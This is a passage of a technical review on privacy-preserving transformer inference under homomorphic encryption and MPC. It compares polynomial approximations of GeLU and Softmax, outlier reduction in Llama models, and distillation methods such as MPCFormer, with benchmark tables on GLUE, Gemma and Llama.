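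### BERT-size models

Dong and colleagues sort eleven private inference systems by whether they need retraining. Six do not, including Iron, NEXUS, SIGMA and their own PUMA, while the other five, including MPCFormer, CrypTen and BOLT, do. The systems that need retraining are mostly those that use crude substitutions rather than close approximations, although CrypTen and BOLT don't fit this pattern neatly.

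CrypTen is meant to compute the true functions, but its series for erf becomes very inaccurate for inputs above 1. Dong and colleagues report that CrypTen does not match the performance of ordinary inference. An approximation that is accurate only near zero can therefore be as damaging as a deliberately crude one.

Coarse rounding can make training necessary even when the polynomials are accurate. BOLT's polynomial for GeLU has an average error of only about 0.001, yet Pang and colleagues fine-tune the model with the secure arithmetic in place. Dong and colleagues attribute this to BOLT's number format, which stores values with few digits. Ditto, another MPC system, also retrains its models to work with shorter numbers.

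BOLT's full system also includes word elimination, which ranks tokens by the attention they receive and discards the least important ones. Pang and colleagues describe its accuracy as comparable to the ordinary model's. Fine-tuning and the discarded tokens affect that accuracy, as do the polynomials.

PUMA gives better evidence, because it runs published models with their original weights. The software loads a model from a public library such as Hugging Face and replaces each call to GeLU or Softmax with its own version. Dong and colleagues tested ten models on eight datasets, covering text classification, generation, summarisation, translation, and the conversion of speech and images to text. They report performance similar to that of the unencrypted models. One reason they give for avoiding retraining is that some users of these systems have little data.

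### A test on Gemma and Llama

Li and colleagues tested SPA, their method for approximating activation functions, on two much newer models, Gemma-4-E2B and Llama-3.2-3B, with all weights frozen. They used four multiple-choice tests with 29,536 questions in total: HellaSwag, MMLU (exam questions on many subjects), Social IQa (everyday social situations) and RACE-high (school reading comprehension). The model's choice was the candidate answer it computed to be the most probable continuation of the question. They also measured perplexity on windows of text from WikiText-2 and C4.

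Gemma's GeLU uses the tanh formula, while the polynomials approximate the erf version, so Li and colleagues put the exact erf version into all 35 layers and used that model as the reference. They fixed the intervals and coefficients before testing, using separate texts from each dataset. Calibrating for each dataset favours the approximations, because a company cannot calibrate its model separately for every kind of text users may send.

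The table compares two versions of SPA with two other methods on Gemma and four on Llama. Orion and ENSI are CKKS systems, and Sylph is Li and colleagues' name for the system by Park and colleagues. The errors come from the polynomials alone, without encryption. Accuracy covers all four tests, and perplexity is for WikiText-2.

| Model | Method | Largest error on [−5, 5] | Largest error on [−20, 20] | Accuracy change, points | Perplexity change |
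|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | SPA-balanced | 0.0000066 | 0.00043 | −0.04 | +0.17% |
| Gemma | SPA-fast | 0.0012 | 0.0050 | +0.01 | −3.23% |
| Gemma | MOAI | 0.0000038 | 0.0045 | +0.02 | +2.88% |
| Gemma | NEXUS | 0.00069 | 0.00070 | −3.01 | 103 of 368 windows failed |
| Llama | SPA-balanced | 0.00018 | 0.00073 | +0.09 | +0.02% |
| Llama | SPA-fast | 0.0205 | 0.0089 | −0.68 | +3.70% |
| Llama | Sylph | 0.00017 | not tested | +0.05 | +0.21% |
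| Llama | Orion | below 0.000001 | 0.00017 | −0.03 | +0.01% |
| Llama | THOR | 0.00000012 | 0.00033 | −0.08 | 1 of 368 windows failed |
| Llama | ENSI | 0.0209 | not tested | −0.62 | +6.22% |

The reference Gemma model answered 55.48 per cent of the questions correctly, and the reference Llama model answered 63.31 per cent. SPA-balanced changed Gemma's score by −0.04 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.14 to +0.07. The interval is narrow because both versions of the model answered the same questions. With different question sets of the same size, chance alone could have shifted the result by about 0.8 points either way. Gemma with its own tanh formula also scored 0.04 points below the erf reference, so SPA-balanced affected accuracy no more than a switch between two standard definitions of GeLU.

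The large loss with NEXUS arose instead because the converted model gave no valid answer to 1,609 questions, or 5.4 per cent of the total, and Li and colleagues counted these as wrong. MMLU accounted for 1,500 of them. Gemma normally gets a little over half of the questions right, so these failures alone would lower its score by about 3 points, which is the entire loss. On the questions it completed, the model did about as well as before conversion.

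The failures probably come from inputs outside the range of the polynomials that choose between GeLU's pieces, where values can grow until they overflow. NEXUS also failed on 534 of the 1,501 windows from C4. On the WikiText-2 windows it completed, perplexity was 0.62 per cent lower than the reference, so an average excluding the failures would have made the method look slightly better than the exact function. Li and colleagues adapted NEXUS to Gemma themselves, and it may work reliably on the smaller models it was designed for. THOR, which had one of the most accurate polynomials, also gave no valid answer to 29 questions.

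### Errors that multiple-choice scores hide

MOAI and SPA-balanced have almost the same accuracy on Gemma, but MOAI raised perplexity by 2.88 per cent, compared with 0.17 per cent for SPA-balanced. MOAI's polynomial is more accurate on [−5, 5] but ten times less accurate on [−20, 20], so the difference in perplexity probably comes from the 12 per cent of channels that needed the wider interval on this text.

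A 2.88 per cent rise in perplexity means that the average loss per token rose by 0.028. Over a ten-token answer, that increase would cut the answer's probability by about a quarter. If it cut the probabilities of all four candidate answers by the same proportion, their order would stay the same and so would the model's choice. Perplexity doesn't depend on a comparison between answers, so a shared error would not cancel out.

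A small drop in accuracy can also hide many changed answers. On MMLU, SPA-fast changed 11.6 per cent of Llama's answers, or about 1,630. Accuracy fell by only 0.88 points, a net loss of about 124 correct answers, because some wrong answers became right and others changed to a different wrong answer. SPA-balanced changed 1.6 per cent of the answers. Counting changed answers is therefore a useful check, and it requires no extra runs.

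The Llama results give a rough idea of how accurate an activation function has to be. SPA-fast and ENSI, whose errors reach about 0.02 on the narrow interval, raised perplexity by 3.7 and 6.2 per cent respectively. SPA-balanced, whose error there is about a hundred times smaller, hardly changed it. Li and colleagues also rounded the polynomial's coefficients and measured perplexity on C4. It rose by 5.7 per cent with one decimal place, 1.2 per cent with two, and only 0.07 per cent with three, even though three places did not keep the function's maximum error below 0.001.

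Perplexity can also mislead. SPA-fast lowered Gemma's perplexity by 3.23 per cent, though a cruder GeLU is unlikely to have improved the model. Gemma's original perplexity was 211, compared with 12 for Llama, so it predicted this text poorly to begin with, perhaps because its developers tuned it for conversation. A small change to such a model may lower its perplexity as easily as raise it. SPA-fast and MOAI have similar errors on the wide interval, and they changed Gemma's perplexity by about the same amount in opposite directions. The size of the change is therefore a better guide to an approximation's quality than its sign, and the Llama figures are easier to trust.

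Li and colleagues replaced only the activation function. They left attention, normalisation and all the weights unchanged, and ran the models without encryption. The test therefore measures the effect of replacing the activation function precisely, but not the combined effect of replacing every function.

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of encryption itself by scoring Llama-3-8B on GLUE with ordinary and encrypted inputs. They report that the error from encryption had a negligible effect on accuracy. We can infer little from this result about how well the encrypted model would write.

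### Extreme values in large models

Converting the whole model requires a suitable input range for every approximated function. *Cachemir* (2026), a system for generating text under CKKS with models up to Llama-3-8B, uses composite polynomials for SiLU and GeLU, a single polynomial for the exponential, and Goldschmidt's iteration for division and the inverse square root. In large language models, a few extreme values can widen several of these ranges at once. The server cannot identify those values, so it has to run the more demanding calculation on all of them.

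Park and colleagues measured this problem in Llama-2-7B and reduced it without retraining. Some of the model's internal values exceed 1,000 when it processes certain special tokens for the first time. These tokens, known as attention sinks, attract a disproportionate share of the attention in many layers.

Park and colleagues place a few of these tokens in front of every prompt, so that the extreme values occur there instead of in the user's text. The prefix is the same for every user and contains nothing confidential, and in Llama each token depends only on itself and the tokens before it. The company can therefore process the prefix once, without encryption, and store the results that later tokens need. The table gives the largest input to each function.

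| Function | Without prefix | With prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 39.24 | 32.78 |
| SiLU | 23.00 | 10.82 |
| RMSNorm | 2,243.97 | 7.65 |

Halving SiLU's input range roughly halves the increase in polynomial degree needed for a given gain in accuracy. By the error formula given earlier, making the error ten times smaller requires raising the degree by about 17 on ±23, but only 8 on ±10.82. The effect on RMSNorm is larger. After Park and colleagues multiply each layer's values by a suitable constant, the inputs to the RMSNorm polynomial differ by at most a factor of 30.

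The prefix does little for the other kind of outlier, which occurs because certain positions in the model's internal vectors tend to hold large values whatever the token. Park and colleagues reduce these outliers by multiplying the vectors by an orthogonal matrix, which rotates a vector without changing its length. For example, a rotation can turn (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4). Both vectors have length 8, but the largest entry is half as big. The company builds the rotation and its inverse into the neighbouring weight matrices in advance. This changes the stored weights, but in exact arithmetic the model computes the same function as before, so it doesn't need retraining.

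The two methods work well together. At the end of the feed-forward block, where a matrix product shrinks each token's list of numbers back to its usual length, the largest output was 310.56 in the original model. The prefix alone reduced it to 12.14, the rotation alone to 14.86, and the two together to 1.92.

These outputs matter because bootstrapping is accurate only for values between −1 and 1. The server therefore divides the values by a known bound before bootstrapping and multiplies them by it afterwards, which also multiplies the bootstrapping error. The loss of precision, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the bound, so the loss is 8.3 bits for a bound of 310.56 and 0.9 bits for a bound of 1.92.

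A value that slightly exceeds the bound is a minor problem in bootstrapping. If it is twice as large as expected, the result loses two further bits. Exceeding a polynomial's interval is a much more serious problem. Park and colleagues therefore use the measured bounds for bootstrapping but leave a margin for the polynomials. They use SiLU intervals of ±16 and ±24, choosing between them by layer and by position in the vector, so that a few outliers do not require the wide interval for all the other values.

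The drop from 83 to 31 in the degree of Park and colleagues' SiLU polynomial, reported by Li and colleagues, may apply to a newer version of the system. Li and colleagues cite the June 2026 revision of the paper, whose title names Llama-3-8B instead of Llama-2-7B. The lower degree reduces the minimum depth from seven to five. It should also cut the number of multiplications between ciphertexts by about 40 per cent, because that number grows roughly with the square root of the degree.

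Softmax inputs still span a wide range even with the prefix. Park and colleagues compute softmax with Cho and colleagues' method of repeated squaring. Park and colleagues' slides about the system give the interval for the scores as [−96, 0]. Two rounds of squaring let the server divide the scores by four, so the polynomial for the exponential, which has degree 15, only has to cover [−24, 0]. They also knew from the measured ranges how large the normalising sums would be in practice. As a result, the main part of the calculation needs 8 levels, compared with 13 in the original method.

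Park and colleagues simulated encrypted inference on ordinary hardware by rounding numbers and adding noise, to find out how much error the models could tolerate.

| Size of error | Llama-2-7B perplexity | Llama-3-8B perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 2⁻⁹ | 5.51 | 6.33 |
| 2⁻¹⁰ | 5.49 | 6.15 |
| 2⁻¹¹ | 5.49 | 6.14 |
| 2⁻¹² | 5.49 | 6.13 |
| Ordinary 16-bit arithmetic | 5.49 | 6.13 |

Llama-3-8B is more sensitive than Llama-2-7B. At the coarsest setting, its perplexity rose by 3.3 per cent, compared with 0.4 per cent for Llama-2-7B. Park and colleagues chose 2⁻¹² as their target, at which neither model had a measurable loss. The setting has to be based on the model that will run, because an engineer who had tested only Llama-2-7B might have settled for two bits less.

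### Unmodified models with fully encrypted prompts

Park and colleagues' system accepts up to 4,096 tokens, but at that length it encrypts only the last 128. The server processes the rest unencrypted, which suits a user who has a private question and background documents that aren't confidential. A hospital with a confidential note would need to encrypt the whole note.

Al Badawi and colleagues apply a stricter standard in their survey. They call a CKKS implementation "model-preserving" only if it runs a standard model unchanged and encrypts the whole prompt, and 20 per cent of implementations meet both conditions. The other 80 per cent do not necessarily need retraining, because a system that keeps its original weights still fails the standard if part of its prompt is public.

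The survey found that the approximations in model-preserving systems keep task accuracy high in models from the two-layer BERT-Tiny to Llama-3-8B. This agrees with the results for PUMA, SPA and MOAI, and contradicts earlier surveys that judged such functions infeasible under homomorphic encryption. The evidence is stronger for classification than for text generation, because task accuracy could stay the same even if perplexity rose by about 3 per cent, as it did for Gemma under MOAI. Al Badawi and colleagues also built a model-preserving system, POLARIS, but its current version runs only BERT-Tiny and BERT-Mini under encryption.

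Al Badawi and colleagues consider speed, not accuracy, the main barrier to practical use. This helps explain why many designers still choose crude substitutions and retrain their models, even though close approximations can let them keep the original weights.

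## Restoring classification accuracy by fine-tuning or distillation

Quad and 2Quad differ so much from GeLU and Softmax that a model needs new weights to work with them. The model's owner can get these weights by fine-tuning on the task's labels or by distilling from the original model. *MPCFormer* tests both methods on BERT-base, which originally averaged 82.8 on GLUE. With Quad and 2Quad, the model averaged 60.9 after fine-tuning alone and 80.3 after distillation.

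### MPCFormer's procedure

The teacher is a BERT model that its owner has already fine-tuned on the task. The owner then takes four steps:

1. Copy the teacher with all its weights, and replace GeLU with Quad and Softmax with 2Quad in the copy. This copy is the student.
2. Run the same training texts through both models and compare three kinds of internal values: the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent the tokens before the first layer), the attention matrices in each layer, and the hidden states (the lists of numbers that each layer passes on).
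3. Adjust the student's weights to reduce the mean squared difference between its values and the teacher's, at a learning rate of 0.00005. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights.
4. Train the student to reproduce the teacher's final outputs, again by squared error, at a learning rate of 0.00001.

In outline, steps 2 and 3 minimise

MSE(E, E′) + Σₗ [MSE(Aₗ, Aₗ′) + MSE(Hₗ, Hₗ′)]

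where MSE is the mean squared error, and E, A and H are the student's embeddings, attention matrices and hidden states. The primes mark the teacher's values, and the sum runs over the 12 layers. The embeddings come before the first replaced function, so they match exactly at the start, and their term only keeps them from drifting.

Li and colleagues took this order of training from TinyBERT, a 2019 method for compressing BERT into a smaller model. MPCFormer's student is as large as its teacher, so it can start with all the teacher's weights.

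Matching the internal values took 5 epochs (passes through the training data) for MNLI and QQP, 10 for QNLI and SST-2, 20 for MRPC, and 50 for CoLA, STS-B and RTE. Matching the final outputs took another 5. Li and colleagues chose these numbers by watching the squared error and did little other tuning. They searched 24 combinations of learning rate, batch size and number of epochs for the fine-tuned models, so more careful tuning does not explain why distillation did better.

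### Why intermediate targets help

Training sends the error signal backwards from the output, multiplying it by the slope of each function it passes through. GeLU's slope stays between −0.13 and 1.13, while Quad's slope, 0.25x + 0.25, is unbounded. It is 2.75 at x = 10 and −2.25 at x = −10, where GeLU's slope is nearly zero.

If the signal were multiplied by a slope of 2.75 in each of 12 layers, it would grow by a factor of about 187,000. LayerNorm and residual connections make such extreme growth unlikely, but one oversized update can push Quad's inputs further from zero, where its slope is steeper.

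Matching the teacher's hidden states at intermediate layers shortens the path that gradients travel. The loss measures an error in the third layer at that layer's own output, so the gradient that corrects it passes back through only one Quad. The third layer still receives gradients from later layers but no longer depends on them alone. Matching the hidden states also keeps the next layer's inputs close to the teacher's usual range, where Quad's slope is moderate.

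The internal values also provide far more to learn from than a label does. A 128-token text, the length Li and colleagues used for GLUE, yields about 3.6 million of them.

Li and colleagues base their account of unstable gradients on earlier work with image networks and report no gradient measurements of their own. In *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) studied similar training failures in BERT-large with its ordinary functions and found the opposite problem. Gradients almost vanished in the lower layers during failed runs, so those layers hardly learned. Quad could cause either problem, since its slope is zero at x = −1 and large far from that point. Training targets in every layer would help with both.

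### Results on GLUE and IMDb

The table gives results for BERT-base with Quad and 2Quad. "Constant answer" is the approximate score of a model that gives the same answer every time. The last column shows how much of the original model's lead over that score the distilled model lost.

| Task | Training examples | Original | Fine-tuned only | Distilled | Constant answer | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
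| MNLI | 393,000 | 84.7 | 70.6 | 84.9 | 33 | none |
| QNLI | 108,000 | 91.7 | 69.8 | 90.6 | 50 | 3% |
| SST-2 | 67,000 | 93.1 | 83.3 | 92.0 | 50 | 3% |
| CoLA | 8,500 | 57.8 | 0 | 52.6 | 0 | 9% |
| STS-B | 5,700 | 89.1 | 36.1 | 80.3 | 0 | 10% |
| MRPC | 3,500 | 90.3 | 81.2 | 88.7 | 81.2 | 18% |
| RTE | 2,500 | 69.7 | 52.7 | 64.9 | 52.7 | 28% |

Scores recovered almost completely on tasks with large datasets but not on those with small ones. The pattern is clearer when the loss is measured as a share of what the model had learned, because that share grows steadily as the dataset shrinks. MRPC lost only 1.6 points and STS-B lost 8.8, but MRPC's score can hardly fall below 81, so its loss is the larger share.

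The nine original scores, counting both MNLI test sets, average 83.3, but the printed average is 82.8, so a half-point difference between printed averages means little.

On IMDb, a set of longer film reviews that Li and colleagues cut to 512 tokens, the original model scored 94.1. The altered model scored 87.3 after fine-tuning and 93.9 after distillation. IMDb has 25,000 training reviews, fewer than SST-2, so dataset size is not the only influence on how much accuracy is recovered. Judging whether a review is favourable is fairly easy, and each long review gives the student more values to match.

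### Scores that amount to guessing

Several of the fine-tuned scores are what a model would get by always choosing the most common answer. *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* (2020), which used its own data split, reports that such a model scores 52.5 or 52.9 on RTE, 81.2 or 81.3 on MRPC, and 0 on CoLA. The fine-tuned model with Quad and 2Quad scored 52.7, 81.2 and 0. At least six of the models that Li and colleagues trained without distillation, including versions of RoBERTa (a retrained variant of BERT) and BERT-large, scored exactly 52.7 on RTE, which would be unlikely if these separate models had learned something.

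Two other papers give a constant-answer score of 0.75 for MRPC, which is consistent with an F1 of 81.2 if 0.75 is the average of F1 and accuracy. A constant answer with an F1 of 81.2 has an accuracy of about 68 per cent, so the average is about 75. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) scores MRPC by that average. Mosbach and colleagues list the same 0.75 but label it F1.

Mosbach and colleagues call a run "failed" if it does no better than always giving the same answer. They found no such instability in BERT-base with its original functions, so the failures in MPCFormer's tests very probably come from replacing those functions.

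Too little training could be another cause. On RTE, 100 epochs of fine-tuning in batches of 64 make about 3,900 updates, while the distilled model had about 15,600 for its internal values alone. But when Li and colleagues ran a wider search on STS-B, with up to 200 epochs and batches as small as 16, the best fine-tuned BERT-base reached a correlation of only about 43, compared with 89.1 for the original model.

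### Starting weights and the amount of data

To test whether copying the teacher's weights matters, Li and colleagues also distilled a student that started from random weights. They trained it for ten times as many epochs and checked that training had converged.

| Task | Teacher's weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| QNLI | 90.6 | 90.6 |
| SST-2 | 92.0 | 90.0 |
| STS-B | 80.8 | 60.0 |
| MRPC | 88.7 | 81.2 |
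| RTE | 64.9 | 58.5 |

Starting the student from copied rather than random weights made no difference with 108,000 training examples, but it made a large difference on the three small tasks. On MRPC, the student with random weights did no better than always giving the same answer. The copied weights contain knowledge of English from BERT's original training, which the student cannot learn from a few thousand sentences.

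Li and colleagues also varied the amount of training data. They conclude that a good student can be trained on about 5 per cent of RTE (roughly 125 examples) or MRPC (roughly 175), or about 2 per cent of QNLI (roughly 2,160) or SST-2 (roughly 1,340).

This seems to conflict with the losses on small tasks, since 2,500 examples should be plenty if 125 are enough for RTE. The apparent conflict arises partly because Li and colleagues plotted each score as a fraction of the student's score with all the data. Their graph shows how much the student gains from more examples of the same task, but not how far it remains below the teacher.

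The fractions also make results on the small tasks look better than they are. A model that always gives the same answer gets 81 per cent of the student's full score on RTE and 92 per cent on MRPC, compared with 55 per cent on QNLI. A student trained on 5 per cent of MRPC could therefore score nearly as well as one trained on all of it, while missing most of what it would learn from the full training set.

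Results from ordinary fine-tuning also suggest that more updates can prevent failed runs but cannot replace the variety of a larger dataset. Mosbach and colleagues cut MRPC, CoLA and QNLI to 1,000 examples each and fine-tuned BERT-large 25 times on each. With the usual three epochs, many more runs failed than on the full datasets. When they trained for as many updates as on the full datasets, the failures almost disappeared, but the scores were still lower than with all the data.

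Some of the loss on small tasks may also be due to chance. The RTE development set, which Li and colleagues probably used for scoring, has about 280 questions, so a loss of 4.8 points is about 13 answers. Chance is less likely to explain the loss on STS-B, because that loss is larger and the task has more test examples.

### Which replacement does the damage

Li and colleagues also tested the replacements separately. The GLUE columns below give the average score on QNLI, CoLA and RTE. Giving the same answer every time would produce an average of about 34.

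| Functions | IMDb, fine-tuned | IMDb, distilled | GLUE, fine-tuned | GLUE, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeLU and Softmax (original) | 94.1 | – | 73.1 | – |
| GeLU and 2ReLU | 93.8 | 94.0 | 71.8 | 72.0 |
| GeLU and 2Quad | 90.6 | 94.0 | 69.7 | 71.0 |
| Quad and Softmax | 87.5 | 94.0 | 43.0 | 72.6 |
| Quad and 2ReLU | 86.8 | 94.0 | 48.2 | 69.8 |
| Quad and 2Quad | 87.3 | 93.9 | 40.8 | 68.4 |

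Without distillation, replacing GeLU with Quad causes nearly all the accuracy loss. A model that keeps GeLU but replaces Softmax with 2ReLU comes within 1.3 points of the original after fine-tuning alone, and distillation adds almost nothing. A model with Quad and the exact Softmax reaches only 43.0 after fine-tuning.

Distillation reverses the ranking, and Quad with the exact Softmax then scores 72.6, higher than any other altered version. A network with Quad can therefore compute nearly everything the original could, and the difficulty is finding the right weights. This fits the unstable-gradient explanation better than the idea that Quad is too inaccurate.

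Crude attention weights are probably easier to fine-tune because the model can adjust the scores that go into them. Under 2Quad with c = 5, a token with a score of −5 gets no weight. The model can therefore learn to ignore a token by moving its score towards −5, even though its original parameters would have produced a different negative score.

Using Quad and 2Quad together lowers the average score by more than the sum of their separate losses. After distillation, Quad alone lowers it by 0.5 points, 2Quad alone by 2.1, and the two together by 4.7. The last figure may be too high, because the separate scores for QNLI, CoLA and RTE given earlier average 69.4, not the printed 68.4. If 69.4 is correct, the combined loss is 3.7 points, which is still more than the 2.6-point sum of the separate losses.

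Based on these results, *SecFormer* keeps an accurate GeLU, replaces Softmax with 2Quad, and uses MPCFormer's training settings. The original BERT-base averages 79.7 on QNLI, CoLA, STS-B, MRPC and RTE. SecFormer averages 75.9 with fine-tuning and 78.8 with distillation, while MPCFormer, which replaces GeLU with Quad and Softmax with 2Quad, averages 48.0 and 75.4.

Distillation helped SecFormer most on the two smallest tasks, raising MRPC from 83.8 to 89.2 and RTE from 63.2 to 69.0. It made almost no difference on CoLA, because fine-tuning had already brought the model to 57.0, close to the original model's 57.8. On the three tasks that both papers report for GeLU with 2Quad, the fine-tuned averages are almost identical, 69.8 for SecFormer and 69.7 for MPCFormer, which makes the result more credible.

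SecFormer's scores probably come from unencrypted models with the exact GeLU, not from runs under MPC. Its table gives PUMA and the ordinary model identical scores on every task, which would be surprising if each score came from a separate encrypted run.

### The failure on BERT-large

BERT-large has 24 layers, twice as many as BERT-base, and Quad with 2Quad works much less well there. *SecFormer* reports the following results.

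| Functions | Training | QNLI | CoLA | STS-B | MRPC | RTE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeLU and Softmax | Original | 92.4 | 61.7 | 90.2 | 90.6 | 75.5 | 82.1 |
| Quad and 2Quad | Fine-tuned | 49.5 | 0 | 0 | 81.2 | 52.7 | 36.7 |
| Quad and 2Quad | Distilled | 87.8 | 0 | 52.1 | 81.4 | 59.2 | 56.1 |
| GeLU and 2Quad | Fine-tuned | 90.8 | 60.8 | 89.0 | 87.6 | 69.7 | 79.6 |
| GeLU and 2Quad | Distilled | 92.0 | 61.3 | 89.2 | 88.7 | 72.6 | 80.8 |

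With Quad and 2Quad, the fine-tuned model scored no better than a constant answer on any of the five tasks. Distillation restored performance on QNLI, the only task with a large dataset, and recovered part of the STS-B score. The CoLA score stayed at 0, and the MRPC score barely changed. The average of 56.1 therefore overstates how usable the model is, because a constant answer would score almost as high on MRPC as the model's 81.4.

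Li and colleagues had reported success with BERT-large, but under easier conditions. They combined Quad with 2ReLU instead of 2Quad, which *SecFormer* says was for the sake of accuracy. They also scored the model on QNLI, RTE and MNLI's two test sets, so three of the four scores came from tasks with over 100,000 training examples. The average of the four fell only from 85.3 to 84.6, and the score on IMDb fell from 95.0 to 94.5.

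Both papers include QNLI and RTE. The distilled BERT-large scored 92.8 on QNLI and 72.2 on RTE with 2ReLU, compared with 87.8 and 59.2 with 2Quad. The choice of Softmax replacement therefore seems to matter more in the deeper model. However, different groups trained the models, which makes the comparison less reliable. *SecFormer* also used settings that Li and colleagues had chosen mainly for BERT-base, and a search for better ones might have narrowed the gap.

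Without distillation, starting from the teacher's weights can be worse than starting from random ones. Across the four scores MPCFormer reports for BERT-large, fine-tuning averaged 43.5 from the teacher's weights and 59.3 from random weights. For BERT-base, the teacher's weights were the better start. One possible reason for the BERT-large result is that weights suited to GeLU produce larger and larger values over the model's 24 layers when Quad replaces GeLU, while random weights start smaller.

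Model size is not the only factor, since BERT-large works well with 2Quad when GeLU is kept accurate. Neither Quad nor 2Quad severely reduces accuracy by itself, so an owner who wants to use 2Quad in a deep model has good reason to keep GeLU accurate. In *SecFormer*'s tests, keeping it accurate made inference only about 5 per cent slower than replacing it with Quad.

### Training with fixed scales

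*Powerformer* (Park, Lee and Lee, 2025), a CKKS system, replaces the divisions in Softmax and LayerNorm with divisions by fixed public numbers, which calls for a different form of distillation. During training, the scale for attention is the largest row sum in a batch of training texts, and the scale for LayerNorm is the largest standard deviation in the batch. After training, constants replace both scales.

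Most tokens then get a scale somewhat larger than their own, which keeps their values small. The values of a few tokens can still grow from layer to layer until they dominate the loss, a problem that the paper calls "feature explosion". A model can have this problem and still classify accurately, so an engineer who checked only accuracy would miss it.

Park, Lee and Lee made three changes to stop it. They merged MPCFormer's two training stages into one, so the student matches the internal values and the final outputs at the same time. They added a loss on the LayerNorm values before the multiplication by γ and the addition of β. They also multiplied the LayerNorm scale by a factor l, usually a little above 1, to leave room for outliers. The following results are averages over three training runs per task.

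| Training | RTE | MRPC | SST-2 | Average | Runs with feature explosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 69.43 | 87.01 | 92.13 | 82.86 | – |
| Two stages | 69.49 | 83.42 | 87.08 | 80.00 | 67% |
| One stage | 68.11 | 86.19 | 91.93 | 82.08 | 33% |
| One stage with the added loss | 70.52 | 86.76 | 92.05 | 83.11 | 0% |

The two-stage method is weak, probably because its last stage trains only on the final outputs and leaves the internal values unconstrained. An ordinary LayerNorm would correct any drift in their scale, but a fixed one cannot. MPCFormer kept the ordinary LayerNorm, so the two-stage method was less risky there.

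The distilled student scored 0.25 points higher than its teacher, but this is too small a difference to count as an improvement, since a single RTE question changes the score on that task by about 0.36 points. Park, Lee and Lee also chose the power and the shift in their attention function, both 5, because that combination scored best out of 16 on these same three tasks. The neighbouring combinations, with powers of 5 or 7 and shifts of 3 to 7, averaged between 82.1 and 82.6, so it is safer to expect a loss of up to a point.

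Longer texts made training less stable. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, Park, Lee and Lee used 256 tokens instead of 128. Accuracy fell from 76.34 to 75.57 per cent, and feature explosion stopped only when l reached 1.9, compared with 1.2 on the shorter texts. The tasks in these tests also have only two possible answers, and the *CGF-Softmax* paper found that the same attention function lost substantial accuracy on tasks with 77 or 150 possible answers.

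Powerformer and SecFormer both keep a close approximation of GeLU and simplify other functions, which is what MPCFormer's separate tests would recommend.

### Distillation in other networks

Distillation has also helped a model other than BERT. *Privacy-Preserving GNN Inference on Financial Transaction Graphs via Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) applied it to a graph network that analyses accounts and the payments between them. The paper replaced every ReLU with a polynomial and retrained the network for 200 epochs. Distillation gave an F1 almost 10 points higher on average than training on the labels alone. With a polynomial of degree 5, the distilled network scored higher than the original. Distillation can therefore be useful even without Quad's steep slopes.

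In *MPC-Minimized Secure LLM Inference* (2024), one stage of distillation is enough after freezing some layers or training only small added matrices, because these changes preserve what the model learned in its original training. The method uses two stages after merging attention heads or replacing functions with faster ones, because these changes disturb that knowledge. The paper reports that plain fine-tuning after such changes leads to a large loss of accuracy. The distillation loss compares hidden states only in the layers that run privately, and the method balances its terms so that none dominates.

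### What the model's owner needs

Distillation requires a good teacher, so the owner must first fine-tune an ordinary model on the task. *SecFormer* chose its teachers from models trained with 24 combinations of learning rate, batch size and number of epochs. An owner who already runs a fine-tuned model as a service can skip this step.

The owner also needs texts like those users will send, but it cannot use the users' own texts because it cannot read them. In the hospital example, the company would need the medical notes it trained its model on, or similar ones. If it had bought the model without the notes, it would have to find others. A close approximation that keeps the original weights needs only a few sample texts for calibration.

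The texts do not need labels at this stage, because MPCFormer's loss compares the student only with the teacher. An owner could therefore add unlabelled texts of the same kind, which might reduce the accuracy lost on tasks with small datasets. Li and colleagues did not test this, and assumed an owner has only the task's dataset and gets the pre-trained weights from elsewhere.

The training involves no cryptography, since the company uses its own model and data. Each update runs a text through both teacher and student, then adjusts the student. With MPCFormer's settings, matching the internal values takes about 15,600 updates for RTE and 61,000 for MNLI, which is modest work for a model the size of BERT-base. The company trains once per task, and every later encrypted query benefits from the simpler functions.

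## Retraining language models to work with polynomials

Retraining on a few thousand sentences with a good teacher model is often enough to restore the accuracy a classifier loses when polynomials replace its original functions. Accuracy is harder to restore in models that generate text, because they have to retain what they learned from billions of words and small internal errors affect their output more.

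### Why next-token prediction is a stricter test

An internal error that doesn't change a classifier's answer can still raise a language model's perplexity. A language model also makes far more predictions than a classifier. For a 128-token text it makes 127, each a choice among perhaps 50,000 tokens.

Language models also tend to be deeper, so an error in an early layer passes through more altered functions before it reaches the output. BERT-base has 12 layers, while Pythia-1.4B, an open language model, has 24 and Llama-2-7B has 32.

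When a model generates text, each token it picks becomes part of its next input. If an altered model picks a different token from the original at 1 per cent of positions, independently each time, there is a 63 per cent chance that the two texts will differ somewhere in the first 100 tokens. After that, the models are continuing different texts. The new token may be just as good, but a bad one affects everything that follows.

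The training data for a general language model is also harder to replace, because the model has to be retrained on texts as varied as the originals, while MPCFormer's student needs texts for only one task. Pythia's original training used about 300 billion tokens from the Pile, a collection of web pages, books, code and academic papers.

### Training the model to use narrower ranges

In 2023, Zimerman, Baruch and colleagues converted language models entirely to polynomials, which they describe as a first for transformers. Their models had 6 and 12 layers (53.3 and 95.8 million parameters) and were trained to predict the next token on WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles totaling about 100 million words.

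They began by replacing Softmax with the scaled-ReLU attention described earlier, dividing each result by the square root of the text's length, and trained the model from random weights. Without the division, the weights grew out of control within a few passes through the data. They had also tried using polynomials in the attention from the start of training, ranging from x² to high-degree approximations of ReLU, but training was unstable, so they kept the ordinary functions until the weights were final.

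Next, they trained the model further with a penalty on wide input ranges, minimising

L = L_original + α · L_range + β · L_variance

where L_original is the usual next-token loss, and α and β set the strength of the penalties. The variance penalty is

L_variance = Σₘ max(variance at LayerNorm m)

The sum runs over the model's LayerNorms, and the maximum covers the current batch of training texts. L_range is a similar penalty on the inputs to the activation functions, including the ReLUs in the attention.

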